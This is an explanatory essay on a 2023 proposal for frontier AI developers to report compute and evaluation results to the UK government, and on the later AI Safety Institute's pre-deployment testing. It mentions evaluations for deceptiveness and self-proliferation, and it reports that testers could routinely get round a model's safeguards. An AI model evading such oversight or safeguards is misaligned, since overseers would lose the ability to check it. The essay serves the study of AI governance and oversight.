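# Mulani and Whittlestone's 2023 Proposal for AI Developers to Share Information with the UK Government

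## Why the UK government could not see new AI capabilities coming in 2023

Nikhil Mulani and Jess Whittlestone published *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, a short policy proposal, in June 2023 on the research blog of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit research organisation. They recommended that the companies training the most capable AI models tell the UK government what those models can do and how much computing power they need, starting before training and continuing after release. The scheme would be a voluntary pilot, with no legal duty to report and no penalty for companies that stayed out. The government had itself suggested such a duty in a white paper three months earlier.

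The post dates from the week of Monday 12 June 2023, since it describes company pledges that the prime minister announced that day as happening "this week". Whittlestone worked at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a UK think tank, where her GovAI profile lists her as Head of AI Policy. Mulani gave no position, only an e-mail address at the Wharton School, the University of Pennsylvania's business school. GovAI published the piece as Mulani and Whittlestone's own view. They had interviewed AI policy researchers, UK officials and staff at frontier developers (which they call "frontier AI labs"), but they do not report how many people they spoke to or what each group told them.

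### Foundation models, training compute and capability evaluations

Developers train a foundation model on broad data, and people can then adapt it to many tasks. The best-known kind is the large language model, the technology behind ChatGPT, which learns from text and can then answer questions, summarise documents or write software. Lawrence, Goldstaub and colleagues (2023) explained to ministers in *The UK foundation models opportunity* that earlier AI systems did well on narrow, tightly specified tasks. The newer models are awkward for a government because their uses are so broad. A regulator of medical devices knows what a medical device is for, but nobody can list every use of a foundation model in advance, so no single regulator's remit covers it.

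A model of this kind contains billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training means running data through the model and adjusting those numbers repeatedly until the model's output improves. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Lawrence and colleagues cite estimates that training GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, cost $5 million to $12 million. They also note that some of the more sophisticated abilities seem to emerge only in very large models trained on very large amounts of data. Compute is therefore a rough guide to how capable the next model will be. Developers also know this figure early, because they must plan and budget for the chips before training starts.

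Developers run capability evaluations to find out what a particular model can do, which compute does not reveal. Some evaluations are benchmarks, fixed sets of scored tasks that measure how well the model does what its developer intended. Others test for unintended abilities, such as helping with a cyberattack or the design of a weapon. By mid-2023 developers were already running both kinds on their own models, but Mulani and Whittlestone judged that the government lacked the capacity or expertise to run some of these tests itself.

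### The UK position in spring 2023

In December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's launch, the AI Council, a committee of outside experts advising the government, sent ministers a memo calling for rapid action on foundation models. In March 2023 the government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce and published a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*.

The March white paper set out general principles for existing regulators to apply in their own fields, without new legislation. The government judged that specific regulatory action on foundation models would be "premature", since it might stifle innovation and slow adoption. Instead, it promised to monitor the risks centrally, with large language models as a core focus. It suggested that officials could track the compute developers use for training, which is simpler to measure than the skills or data that go into a model,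 perhaps through "statutory reporting requirements" for models above a certain size. It did not specify the size or a timetable. It asked respondents whether measuring compute was a potential governance tool, and cautioned that the measure might become less useful if open-source development spread. The white paper had therefore already raised half of what Mulani and Whittlestone would propose in June, and in a compulsory form, though the government had not committed to it.

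Mulani and Whittlestone chose the Office for Artificial Intelligence, a policy unit inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), to receive the reports. The government had set it up to carry out a 2018 deal with the AI industry and later expanded it, according to the Institute for Government's late 2023 explainer, *Artificial intelligence*. Its job was to oversee the national AI strategy and encourage safe and innovative use of the technology.

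The Taskforce had a different origin. When the government gave it £100 million on 24 April, the stated purpose was to build "sovereign" national capability. The law firm Akin, in *The United Kingdom announces that it will devote £100 million* (2023), summarised the plan as safe and reliable models to rival ChatGPT, with pilots in public services within six months. That is industrial policy. Seven weeks later Sunak (2023), in *PM London Tech Week speech*, presented the £100 million as spending on AI safety, more than any other government had dedicated. Outside government, the Tony Blair Institute's *New National Purpose* contained a call for the Taskforce to report directly to the prime minister. The machinery for watching AI was still moving about when Mulani and Whittlestone wrote, and they allowed that the Taskforce could house their scheme instead of the Office. (It became the core of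 the AI Safety Institute that November.)

In the same speech, Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had committed to give the UK "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". He did not specify which models, how early, or what officials could do with them. A week later, The Next Web reported in *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) that it was still unclear what type of data the companies had promised to share.

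Mulani and Whittlestone welcomed the pledges of access but doubted that they were enough. This kind of access, now usually called pre-deployment access, begins when a model is finished, so officials who test the model learn what it can do only shortly before everyone else does. They also cannot work out from using it how much compute went into it, or what its developer found in tests that the government could not repeat.

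### The "foresight gap"

Mulani and Whittlestone describe a "foresight gap": the government wants to be ready for new AI capabilities but cannot see them coming. They argue that developers add capabilities faster than a government can design and implement policy, so officials learn about a capability when the public does and only then begin work. This leads to "hasty and panicked" policymaking, and they give the aftermath of ChatGPT as an example. If the government knew about a capability some months ahead, it could prepare for it.

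Mulani and Whittlestone's claim about speed is largely asserted, as they give no figures on how fast capabilities were growing or how long policy takes. As evidence of panic, they cite the reactions of privacy regulators and education officials. These are fair examples of bodies caught by surprise, but they describe the UK's central government less well, since it had responded to ChatGPT with a taskforce and a consultation.

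Mulani and Whittlestone make a stronger argument when they point out that AI companies were publishing less, since a government with no inside knowledge relies on what companies publish to follow the technology. Until recently, developers had disclosed compute and design details when they released a large model. OpenAI withheld both when it released GPT-4 in March 2023, citing competition and safety. One release is weak evidence of a trend, but GPT-4 was the most prominent model at the time, and both of OpenAI's reasons would apply even more strongly to later models. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulating AI in the UK* also says that foundation models were too often "black boxes", with limited information available to the government and regulators.

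Mulani and Whittlestone also worry that the time between building a capability and announcing it may grow as developers adopt more thorough safety checks before release. The checks are welcome, but the longer a model spends in testing, the longer it exists without the government knowing about it. A careful company could therefore leave officials further behind than a careless one. The early-access pledges would not necessarily fix this, because a company could honour them by giving access only in the last weeks before release.

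AI developers already have the information the government lacks, and they may be willing to share it. They have the compute figures because they pay for the compute, and they have evaluation results because they run the evaluations. As evidence of willingness, Mulani and Whittlestone quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had said he wanted the government to have "much more insight into what companies like ours are doing", and wanted it immediately. His statement and the three pledges make a voluntary scheme look feasible, but they do not show that companies would agree to particular terms. Altman was speaking in an interview, in general terms, about a government's insight into companies training above some level of capability. He did not offer to disclose compute figures before a training run, and OpenAI had declined to publish such figures for GPT-4 three months earlier. The two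 positions are compatible, since a company may tell an official in confidence what it will not tell a competitor. A pilot could test whether companies would do so.

### From public monitoring to private reports

Whittlestone had already made a version of this argument in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, which she and Jack Clark posted in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. They proposed that governments build their own capacity to measure AI systems and track the results over time. Whittlestone was then at the University of Cambridge, and Clark was at Anthropic.

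Whittlestone and Clark believed that governments could monitor AI without much difficulty. The field constantly produced data about itself, but governments were failing to collect it. Officials could count papers to see which areas of research were growing, follow scores on standard benchmarks, test commercial products for bias, and estimate training compute from companies' papers about their models. Whittlestone and Clark wanted this work done inside government so that it would answer policymakers' questions. They feared a "measurement body" with no connection to the parts of government that make decisions.

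They also predicted that without such a system, the knowledge gap between companies and governments would widen, a new product would take policymakers by surprise, and this would lead to "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed lawmaking". The 2023 post describes the months after ChatGPT's release in much the same terms.

The two proposals use different sources of information. In 2021, Whittlestone and Clark said they were not seeking privileged access to companies' internal information. Governments would use public sources and have the same access as an ordinary customer, except for confidential exchanges about emerging security threats. The 2023 proposal relies almost entirely on information that companies' customers cannot see. Its central document, the training run report, would reach officials before the model existed.

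GPT-4 explains much of the change, since a government cannot get compute figures from papers that no longer include them. The later proposal is also much narrower. It drops bias in deployed products, the spread of AI through the economy and the comparison of national research strengths, and covers only a few companies, their largest models and one office to receive the reports. A minister could start it within months, unlike a general programme of measurement.

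### Whether information was what the government lacked

Mulani and Whittlestone's whole argument assumes, without testing it, that a government that knows about new AI capabilities earlier will act earlier. The UK's record in the spring of 2023 offers evidence both for and against this.

In the white paper, the UK government defended its caution partly by saying that researchers had not agreed on how foundation models work, what risks they pose or even what they can do. Reports from developers would have given it information on at least the models' capabilities. The problem continued after 2023. Influence's *February AI policy update* (2026) describes that year's International AI Safety Report, the work of more than a hundred experts, as an aid to policymakers facing an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may mean relying on weak evidence, while waiting may allow harm to occur first.

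But the government also cited the fear of stifling innovation, and no number of reports would have removed that fear. The AI Council's memo also counts against the theory that the government held back for lack of foresight. Ministers had expert advice to act quickly, and their first large commitment was money to build British models. The passage on compute is the strongest evidence against the theory. The government had identified a useful kind of information, explained why it was easy to assess, and named a legal means of getting it. Lack of foresight cannot explain why it then went no further than a consultation question. That choice was political, although the government was still consulting in June, so the delay was not yet long.

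A lack of concrete policy proposals and the difficulty of hiring experts also mattered. Ben Garfinkel, GovAI's director, wrote in its *Annual Report 2023* that these problems left governments and companies unsure what to do, even though they felt pressure to act. The Institute for Government called the UK "tentative" on general-purpose AI and found it unclear whether the promised monitoring would produce a capable unit at the centre of government. Bronwyn Howell raised a more basic objection in *Who Will Monitor the AI Monitors?* (2024). Regulators always know less than the firms they oversee, but Howell argued that in AI even the insiders are still learning what their systems can do. Companies cannot report abilities they have not discovered, which limits capability evaluations but hardly affects reporting on compute, because a developer knows fairly accurately how much it will use before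 it begins.

Advance notice is most useful where officials can act without Parliament. Mulani and Whittlestone had such uses in mind: technical standards, guidance from regulators, and plans for a national security incident. A few months' warning could plausibly help officials prepare these sooner. It would help much less with legislation, which takes longer than a training run and needs ministers' support.

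Others who agreed that the government lacked information were more willing to compel companies to provide it. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023) lists mandatory disclosure by companies, for example about compute, among the ways to fill the government's gaps. Whittlestone herself did not regard voluntary reporting as sufficient regulation. Her organisation, CLTR, responded to the white paper in *Written evidence submitted to DSIT*, recommending the same voluntary pilot alongside mandatory standards for all foundation model developers. It argued that the pilot would give the government the visibility it needed to design regulation well. In July she was one of six lead authors on *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), which made a case for regulating the most capable models. On this view, the reports were preparation for regulation, and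 their value would depend on the government's willingness to regulate.

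## What developers would report, when and to whom

Mulani and Whittlestone propose that developers write a training run report for each large model and send the Office for Artificial Intelligence a fuller version at each stage of the model's development. They compare the report to a model card, a factsheet that developers publish when they release a model. The main difference is that officials would receive the first version of the report before training began.

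### The contents of a training run report

Half of the report concerns capability evaluations. The developer would describe the model's intended uses and give its benchmark scores on the relevant tasks. It would also list every evaluation it had run, with the results. These would include tests for harmful tendencies, such as bias or deceptiveness, and for dangerous capabilities, such as cyber-offence, weapon design and "self-proliferation" (a model's ability to spread copies of itself). The developer would also state how large the testing effort was, who took part and what safeguards were in place. Officials would need these details to interpret a reassuring result, because a brief search by a few people is weak evidence that a problem is absent.

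The other half concerns compute. The developer would report the number of operations, the training time in GPU-hours (one hour of work by one AI chip), the number and type of chips, how the network connects them, where they are and which company provides them. Officials could use the figures to forecast what later models will be able to do, and so how quickly policy needs to change. Mulani and Whittlestone add that compute figures help estimate climate impact, and that developers might report energy use directly. They do not explain why they want the location and provider, which contribute little to a forecast but would help officials check that the chips exist or judge how well the developer protects them.

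The list leaves out training data. Mulani and Whittlestone added it two months later in a paper with three colleagues, *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* (Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues, 2023). The similar regime proposed there would cover intended functions, compute, benchmark results and details of the training datasets. They suggested summarising this information in model cards and collecting the cards in a central register for decision-makers. But developers would release the cards together with the models, so the cards would give officials no advance notice.

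### Which models, and at what stages

Developers would report only on new foundation models that were especially compute-intensive or had especially general capabilities. Mulani and Whittlestone set no numerical threshold for compute and no test of generality. The government and a handful of companies could agree on both during a pilot, but until then each developer could decide for itself that a model didn't need to be reported.

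The standard level for additional scrutiny later became 10^26 FLOP, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). Any fixed number goes out of date, because better algorithms reduce the compute that an advanced model needs. For this reason, LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends using a threshold only as a filter that triggers a closer look, with a procedure for revising it.

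A different weakness of the generality criterion is that nobody can measure how general a model is before it exists. In practice, compute would have to trigger the first report. But OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. A compute threshold set between the two would have required a report on GPT-4.5 but not on GPT-5. Officials could still have asked for a report on GPT-5 because of its general capabilities, but only once OpenAI had something to test.

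Mulani and Whittlestone proposed that developers report before training, periodically during training, before deployment and after deployment. They wanted at least one month's notice before training and another month's before deployment, "if possible". They do not say how often developers should report during training, or what the report after deployment should add. The proposal does not include incident reporting, an obvious candidate for that last report. Janjeva and colleagues treat incident sharing as a separate measure.

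Before deployment, a company could also let officials use the finished model. Mulani and Whittlestone treat this access as a complement to the reports, because officials would get it late and could not learn every test result from it, or how much compute the developer used. They accept that officials may learn things from the model that are not in the report. The scheme is considerably stronger with both, because using the model would be officials' only direct way to check the developer's test results.

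### An invented training run

Suppose that a developer plans to train a model on 25,000 A100 chips for 90 days, starting on 1 March, and to release it on 1 September. The company and the dates are invented, but the A100 is a real chip, and NVIDIA, its manufacturer, gives its peak speed as 312 trillion operations a second for calculations with 16-bit numbers. Chips in a large training run never reach their peak, because they spend time waiting for data. Epoch AI's *Estimation* puts typical utilisation at 30% to 50%, and the developer in this example expects 40%:

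25,000 chips × 90 days × 24 hours = 54 million chip-hours

54 million chip-hours × 3,600 seconds × 312 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP

That is about a quarter of the later 10^26 threshold. The total would be 1.8 × 10^25 at 30% utilisation and 3.0 × 10^25 at 50%, so the planned figure is only moderately uncertain.

| Stage in the invented case | What officials could learn | What they still would not know |
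|---|---|---|
| 1 February, a month before training | Planned compute, chips, location and provider; intended uses | Any test result for this model |
| Mid-April, halfway through training | Compute used so far, delays, early test results | Abilities that appear later in training |
| 1 August, a month before release | Final compute, full test results, the testers and their safeguards | Abilities that no tester looked for |
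| After 1 September | Results of any further tests | Problems that the developer has not found or not disclosed |

Officials would hear of the model seven months before the public. If they had access only to the finished model, they might get a few weeks' notice. From the April report, they could also see whether training was going to plan. If utilisation was 35%, for example, the developer would have to train for about 13 more days to reach the planned total.

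Developers' figures would be much better than any estimate officials could make from public sources. Epoch AI classes its estimate of GPT-4's training compute as "speculative", a label it uses when the true value could plausibly be 31 times higher or lower. Epoch had to rely on second-hand reports of the hardware and training time. When a developer discloses the chip type, number of chips, training time, number format and utilisation, anyone can calculate the training compute by simple multiplication.

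The proposed report would contain most of those items, so officials could check whether its figures are consistent. If the developer in the example reported 54 million chip-hours but only 1 × 10^25 FLOP, its chips would have run at about 16% of peak, well below the normal range, and officials could ask why. However, Mulani and Whittlestone do not ask for utilisation or number format, so officials would need to request both. Number format matters because the A100's peak for ordinary 32-bit calculations is 19.5 trillion operations a second, a sixteenth of the 16-bit figure.

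Mulani and Whittlestone ask for evaluation results at the "pre-training" stage, but a report filed before training cannot contain test results for the model. The developer could at most supply results from earlier or smaller models and a forecast based on them. Such forecasts have limits even for the company making them, as Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Developers can use pretraining loss, which measures how well a model can compress text after the first phase of training, to forecast how strong the model will be at that point. Pretraining loss does not reflect the second phase, reinforcement learning, in which the model learns skills such as writing code and solving science problems. An early forecast could therefore miss some of the abilities a security official would most want to know about.

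The timetable also suits the training runs of 2023 better than later ones. OpenAI took 90 to 100 days to train GPT-4, according to Lee's *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (2025). By December 2025, one Microsoft data centre could do 23 runs of that size in a month. A developer with such a data centre could finish the hypothetical run in under two days, which would make a report "during training" of little use. However, developers have used much of the extra capacity for larger runs, which still take time, and for more experiments. The proposed reports would cover only new models that pass the threshold, not experiments.

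### Who would read the reports

Mulani and Whittlestone proposed a team of one policy manager and two subject-matter experts. The experts could come on secondment through DSIT's Expert Exchange or from publicly funded technical groups such as the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government body that advised on data and AI. GovAI also offered to take part in secondments or help arrange them. Three people could probably keep up with reports from a few companies, but two experts are less likely to be able to judge the quality of tests in fields as different as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

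Mulani and Whittlestone called the Office for Artificial Intelligence a "natural home" for the team. Before the white paper, CLTR had recommended that a central body such as the CDEI or the Office invest in monitoring AI progress and its inputs. Mulani and Whittlestone also considered the Foundation Model Taskforce and a more independent body modelled on the Cyber Security Information Sharing Partnership. That scheme, part of the National Cyber Security Centre, lets organisations exchange information about threats in confidence. It is a closer match for the task than a policy unit because its members already share facts they would not publish.

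Only a few highly trusted members of the team would see unredacted reports. The team and the companies would agree a protocol stating how recipients could use each piece of information and whether they could pass it on. The proposal suggested modelling this on the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of colour labels that the US cybersecurity agency uses to show how widely a recipient may share something. Later, the government could build the rules into a data portal that limited what each user could see.

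Other parts of government would receive policy recommendations rather than the reports. Mulani and Whittlestone list three kinds of recipient:

- Standards and expert bodies, such as the AI Standards Hub, the CDEI and the British Standards Institution, could use the advice to write technical standards, including benchmarks for sorting foundation models into legal categories.
- Regulators, including the Equality and Human Rights Commission and the members of the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, could use it for guidance on transparency and on preventing large-scale risks.
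- Security and scientific advisers, among them the National Security Council and the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies, could use it to plan for misuse and safety failures.

Outside organisations such as the Alan Turing Institute, the Oxford Internet Institute and GovAI could comment on the recommendations, which Mulani and Whittlestone thought would bring in a wider range of views. The arrangement protects companies' secrets but makes the recommendations somewhat less persuasive. A regulator would have to act on them, and outside experts would have to comment on them, without seeing the evidence, unless the protocol allowed the team to release particular facts.

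If the pilot worked, Mulani and Whittlestone expected it to cover more types of information and more developers abroad. They also wanted it to coordinate with foreign and international bodies, such as the AI measurement programme at the US standards agency NIST.

### Leaks, revealing tests and duplicate requests

Developers might fear that their secrets would reach competitors or people who would misuse them. Mulani and Whittlestone reply that a small unit with strict security would be unlikely to leak, though it would have to take the risk seriously to win companies' cooperation. A small team limits the number of people who could reveal something. But it would also hold the dangerous test results and chip locations of several leading developers in one place, which makes it a more attractive target for a foreign intelligence service than any one of those companies.

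Reporting might also discourage developers from looking for dangers, because a company that never tests whether its model can help design a weapon will have no awkward result to report. Mulani and Whittlestone suggest giving developers specific assurances about how officials may use the information. The report would also include the size and scope of a developer's testing, which helps a little because it shows officials what the developer has not tested.

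The assurances are harder to write than the proposal implies. Companies would want a promise that officials would not use a report against them, and some of the regulators due to receive advice can investigate and fine them. But a broad promise would restrict the government when a report reveals a serious danger, which is when reports matter most. Mulani and Whittlestone say only that protection from liability "could conceivably be worthwhile". Ministers could make some promises about the government's own conduct, but they would probably need legislation to protect a company from lawsuits by others. The pilot could then no longer start quickly, which is its main practical advantage.

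If several bodies asked for the same information, companies might share less of it or share it less carefully. Mulani and Whittlestone therefore propose that developers report to a single body, and they advise officials to prevent duplicate requests as the scheme grows. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) instead envisages trusted recipients in industry as well as government.

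### Why reporting would be voluntary

Mulani and Whittlestone similarly argue against compulsion on the grounds that a legal duty might reduce the amount and quality of what companies share. They give no evidence for this, but it is plausible. A company that is legally required to share information has reason to let its lawyers decide what the law requires and send nothing more, while one that volunteers may answer follow-up questions.

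Yet Whittlestone and four co-authors, one of them at OpenAI, also called on the government to explore requiring companies to report training runs above a "very high" threshold, and possibly to apply for a licence later. Their *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review* (Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues, 2023) described a voluntary pilot as a possible first step, with companies "particularly committed to responsible development", of which they believed there would be several.

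CLTR placed the pilot in a similar sequence in its 2023 response to the white paper consultation. It sorted AI risks by whether they arise from models' development, proliferation, deployment or wider effects on society. It argued that regulation should first make these risks visible, through the pilot, then define good practice, then enforce it. CLTR recommended mandatory standards, as well as groundwork for regulating the most capable models. It endorsed the promised central monitoring function and advised running it on the "three lines of defence" model, which separates the people who manage a risk from those who oversee them and those who audit both. The response is not independent support for the pilot, because Whittlestone worked at CLTR.

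Mulani and Whittlestone held three rounds of interviews for the proposal, first with policy researchers, including some at GovAI and at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington. They then spoke to officials from bodies including the Office for Artificial Intelligence, the Government Office for Science, the Foreign Office and the Competition and Markets Authority, and finally to staff at frontier developers. These were the right kinds of people to consult, but the proposal does not report what each group said. Readers therefore cannot tell whether those consulted agreed with it, whether any developer would have handed over a particular item on the list, or whether the Office for Artificial Intelligence wanted the job. Mulani and Whittlestone list no officials from a security agency, although they expected some of the most serious uses of the reports to be in security.

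### A developer with something to hide

A company could defeat the scheme by staying out of it. It could also join but withhold a worrying test result, which officials would have no power to demand. Mulani and Whittlestone came close to conceding this in August 2023, when they wrote with Janjeva and other colleagues that developers' incentives to provide visibility "are often limited" and that policy intervention would be crucial. Some companies do volunteer information. In 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* included figures on how the company allocates its compute. But Anthropic chose those measures itself, and a company with something to hide could choose measures that don't reveal it.

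The compute half of the report is harder to falsify, because other companies make the chips and often run the data centres. *Future of compute review*, an earlier evidence submission by a group of AI governance experts, points out that the supply of compute is highly centralised. If officials had the suppliers' records, they could check a developer's figures against them. Whittlestone and colleagues suggested making compute providers check who their largest customers are, as banks must, but the pilot included no such requirement.

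Test results leave no such trail outside the company, so officials would need to hear from the people who ran the tests. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a paper on the US federal government, proposes regular interviews, perhaps monthly, with researchers at the three to five leading developers, and a well-known hotline for whistleblowers. The three-person team could have attempted both without a new law. Companies would still have to let their staff speak in interviews, and an employee would have to be willing to take the risk of using the hotline.

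A pilot that only some developers joined could still have been useful for forecasting. The leading developers were training similar models on similar chips, so officials could have got a fair idea of what one company would soon be able to build from honest reports by two others. But they would have learned almost nothing from those reports about whether that company was testing its model properly.

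## The AI Safety Institute and the first responses, 2023 to 2024

In October 2023, four months after Mulani and Whittlestone made their proposal, the UK government published its own list of what developers might tell officials about a model. It was longer than the proposal's list of what a training run report should contain, but developers did not have to supply anything on it. Over the following year, the government focused on testing models rather than collecting reports on them.

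### The government's list of disclosures

The UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* on 27 October 2023, days before an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Its chapter on model reporting and information sharing lists what a developer would report. Before training, the developer would describe the model's architecture, training data, and intended uses and users. It would state the most compute it planned to use, where the compute was and who provided it, and explain why the training run was safe enough to start.

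During training, the developer would send updates at each evaluation checkpoint. At release, it would give the government full details of the model, its risks and its testing, and publish those details without the commercially sensitive or dangerous parts.

| | Training run report (June 2023) | Government's list (October 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Operations, GPU-hours, chips, networking, location, provider | Planned maximum, location, provider |
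| Before training | Intended uses and test results | Intended uses, evidence from smaller models, predicted dangerous capabilities |
| During training | Fuller versions of the report | Test results, and whether the developer expected any dangerous capabilities |
| At release | All tests and results, with the size and scope of the testing | The same, plus training data, abilities with and without safeguards, and monitoring plans |
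| Incidents | Not included | Incidents and near misses |
| Notice | A month before training and before release, if possible | Not specified |
| Recipient | Office for Artificial Intelligence | "Relevant government authorities" |

One flaw in the June proposal was that it called for test results before the model existed. Under the government's version, a developer would instead supply results from smaller models and a prediction of what the finished model could do. Officials could later compare the prediction with the finished model, and after a few models they would know how far to trust that company's forecasts.

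The list is less detailed on compute. It does not mention the number and type of chips or the hours they would run, so officials could not check a developer's total by calculating it themselves.

The larger change is that developers would have to defend their plans. Mulani and Whittlestone wanted information that would help officials forecast and prepare, whereas the government's list includes an argument that the training run poses no unacceptable risk. But nobody had the power to reject that argument. The government called its paper a "potential menu" for a very small number of companies and said it was not mandating any particular combination of practices. It also admitted that the authorities that would receive the information might still be under development. Mulani and Whittlestone's June proposal was more practical on this point because it named an office and a notice period.

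On the same day, leading developers published their safety policies at the Technology Secretary's request, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. These public documents described how each company handled risk in general, so they were a poor substitute for confidential reports on particular models.

### AISI's original remit

In November the government turned the Taskforce, by then called the Frontier AI Taskforce, into AISI. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government said AISI's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Mulani and Whittlestone had described a very similar problem, which they called the foresight gap, but the government's main remedy was different from theirs. AISI would test advanced models itself, carry out safety research and help information move between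 companies, governments, researchers and the public.

Ministers gave two reasons for government testing. Most evaluations of the leading models took place inside the companies that made them, and outsiders could not verify the results. Some tests also required secret national security knowledge that only governments had. The June proposal would have left officials largely dependent on the developers' own tests.

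When AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, arrived in June 2023, the whole of DSIT employed one AI researcher, according to the UK AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024). By May 2024, AISI had more than 30 technical researchers, compared with the two experts that the reporting team in the June proposal would have had.

The founding document is much vaguer about information from developers. The government acknowledged that developers had no clear channels for sharing it with officials, and suggested that AISI "could act as a trusted intermediary". Where regulators did not already provide a process for companies to disclose information about their systems to bodies responsible for public safety, AISI might also support one. Sharing would be voluntary, and the government specified no form, timetable or list of contents. It wrote more about how AISI would pass on its own findings, for example to the new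 Central AI Risk Function in DSIT.

AISI was not a regulator and had no right to test models. It would not certify any model as safe or take responsibility for a decision to release one. In June 2023 the three companies had pledged to give the Taskforce access to their models, and the government said only that it would "seek" the same access for AISI.

### Access to models after Bletchley

At the Bletchley summit on 2 November 2023, Sunak announced that governments and companies had agreed to test new models before release. The agreement seemed to settle the question of access, though UKTN's *Companies agree to test safety of AI models before release, says Sunak* (2023) noted that it was unclear whether it was binding.

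The UK government's published statement, *Safety Testing* (2023), contains little that could bind anyone. Ten countries, the European Union and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, recognised the importance of working together on testing and agreed that models should be tested before and after deployment. The statement does not specify which models companies would hand over, how long before release, or what testers could do with them. It also gives governments a role in testing models "developed within their countries", which was awkward for the UK because most of the companies were American.

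By 5 February 2024, AISI had begun testing models before release, as Hogarth (2024) announced in *Third progress report*. In April, Politico reported that most of the leading companies were not taking part. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, summarised Politico's report in its newsletter, saying that only London-based Google DeepMind had shared its models with AISI before release, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not.

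It was hard to establish whether the other companies had broken a promise. Their replies to Politico apparently did not dispute that there was an agreement, but nobody had published terms more specific than the summit statement, and a company could fail to provide access without contradicting it. This is a practical argument for the written protocol that Mulani and Whittlestone wanted officials and companies to agree on, although their protocol covered how recipients could use information rather than when companies had to supply it.

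A month later, UK AISI reported "real engagement" from leading companies on testing before release. It also said it had tested one frontier model before deployment, which is consistent with Politico's account.

Anthropic then gave AISI access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it in June. Hersey (2024), in *Anthropic shared latest AI model with UK AI safety institute*, understood this to be only the second model any company had submitted, after one from Google DeepMind. AISI tested a near-final version and shared the results with its US counterpart.

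The forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* argued that AISI had probably received only shallow access to the model, because Anthropic had described its techniques for getting past the model's refusals as internal. The post inferred this from Anthropic's silence, so the evidence is fairly weak. If the post is right, the test fell short of the UK government's own advice in *Emerging processes*, which recommended giving outside testers a version of the model without its safeguards and the ability to train it further. Such access matters because a model that refuses to answer a dangerous question may still be able to answer it, and users may later find a way to get the answer.

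AISI and the US AI Safety Institute published the first detailed results in November 2024, from their joint evaluation of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes separate but complementary tests of the model's abilities in biology, cybersecurity and software development, and of the strength of its safeguards. The testers asked the model questions, gave it software tools and tasks to complete, and tried to make it answer malicious requests.

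AISI's cybersecurity test had 47 challenges, 32 of which it had written privately. Private challenges are useful because the answers cannot have been in a model's training data. The new model solved 36% of the challenges at "apprentice" level, against 29% for the best of the older models. On general reasoning tasks it scored 47%, against 35%. AISI also found that it could routinely get round the model's safeguards. It did not publish its results on biology.

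Anthropic received the findings before it released the model on 22 October, and the public saw them four weeks later. Officials and the developer could therefore learn something new from this kind of access before release, including results that the government preferred to keep private. The two institutes called their findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources. Their published summary contains nothing about training compute or the next model, the main things Mulani and Whittlestone thought officials could not learn from access alone.

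The two institutes also tested OpenAI's o1 before its release in December, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. By the end of 2024, all three companies that had pledged access in June 2023 had provided it for at least one model. They did so voluntarily, but late and on terms they largely controlled.

### The Seoul commitments

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The seventh commitment, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), deals with transparency. Companies would tell the public how they were carrying out the other commitments, unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit. They should still share the more detailed information with "trusted actors, including their respective home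 governments or appointed body".

This was the closest the companies had come to promising confidential reports to governments. It still fell far short of a training run report, because the information concerned how a company was keeping its safety commitments, and the text contains no schedule or request for compute figures. Each company could also judge for itself when disclosure would do more harm than good.

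The reference to home governments helped the UK less than it helped the United States, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta could satisfy it by reporting to the US government. AISI might count as another trusted actor, but the companies did not have to treat it as one. Mulani and Whittlestone had hardly considered this problem. They expected more foreign developers to be included only later, although two of the three developers that had already pledged access were American.

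### Rival designs: legal duties and reciprocity

In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute called for government pilots and mandatory reporting by developers. Events in early 2024 support its case for mandatory reporting, since even public pledges had not secured prompt access. But a mandate alone would not make reports candid or complete, which was the reason Mulani and Whittlestone gave for avoiding one.

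In April 2024, Noam Kolt of the University of Toronto and nine co-authors published *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, in which they tried to design incentives for candid reporting. Three of the ten worked on it while at Google DeepMind, so it partly reflects what people inside a frontier developer thought was workable.

Kolt and colleagues divide the information into three categories according to its subject:

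- **Development and deployment:** current and planned training runs, compute, data, training techniques and uses of the model. Only governments would receive this.
- **Risks and harms:** test results, dangerous capabilities, incidents and near misses. Governments, other participating developers and independent experts would receive this.
- **Mitigations:** safeguards, security standards and internal controls. The same three groups would receive this.

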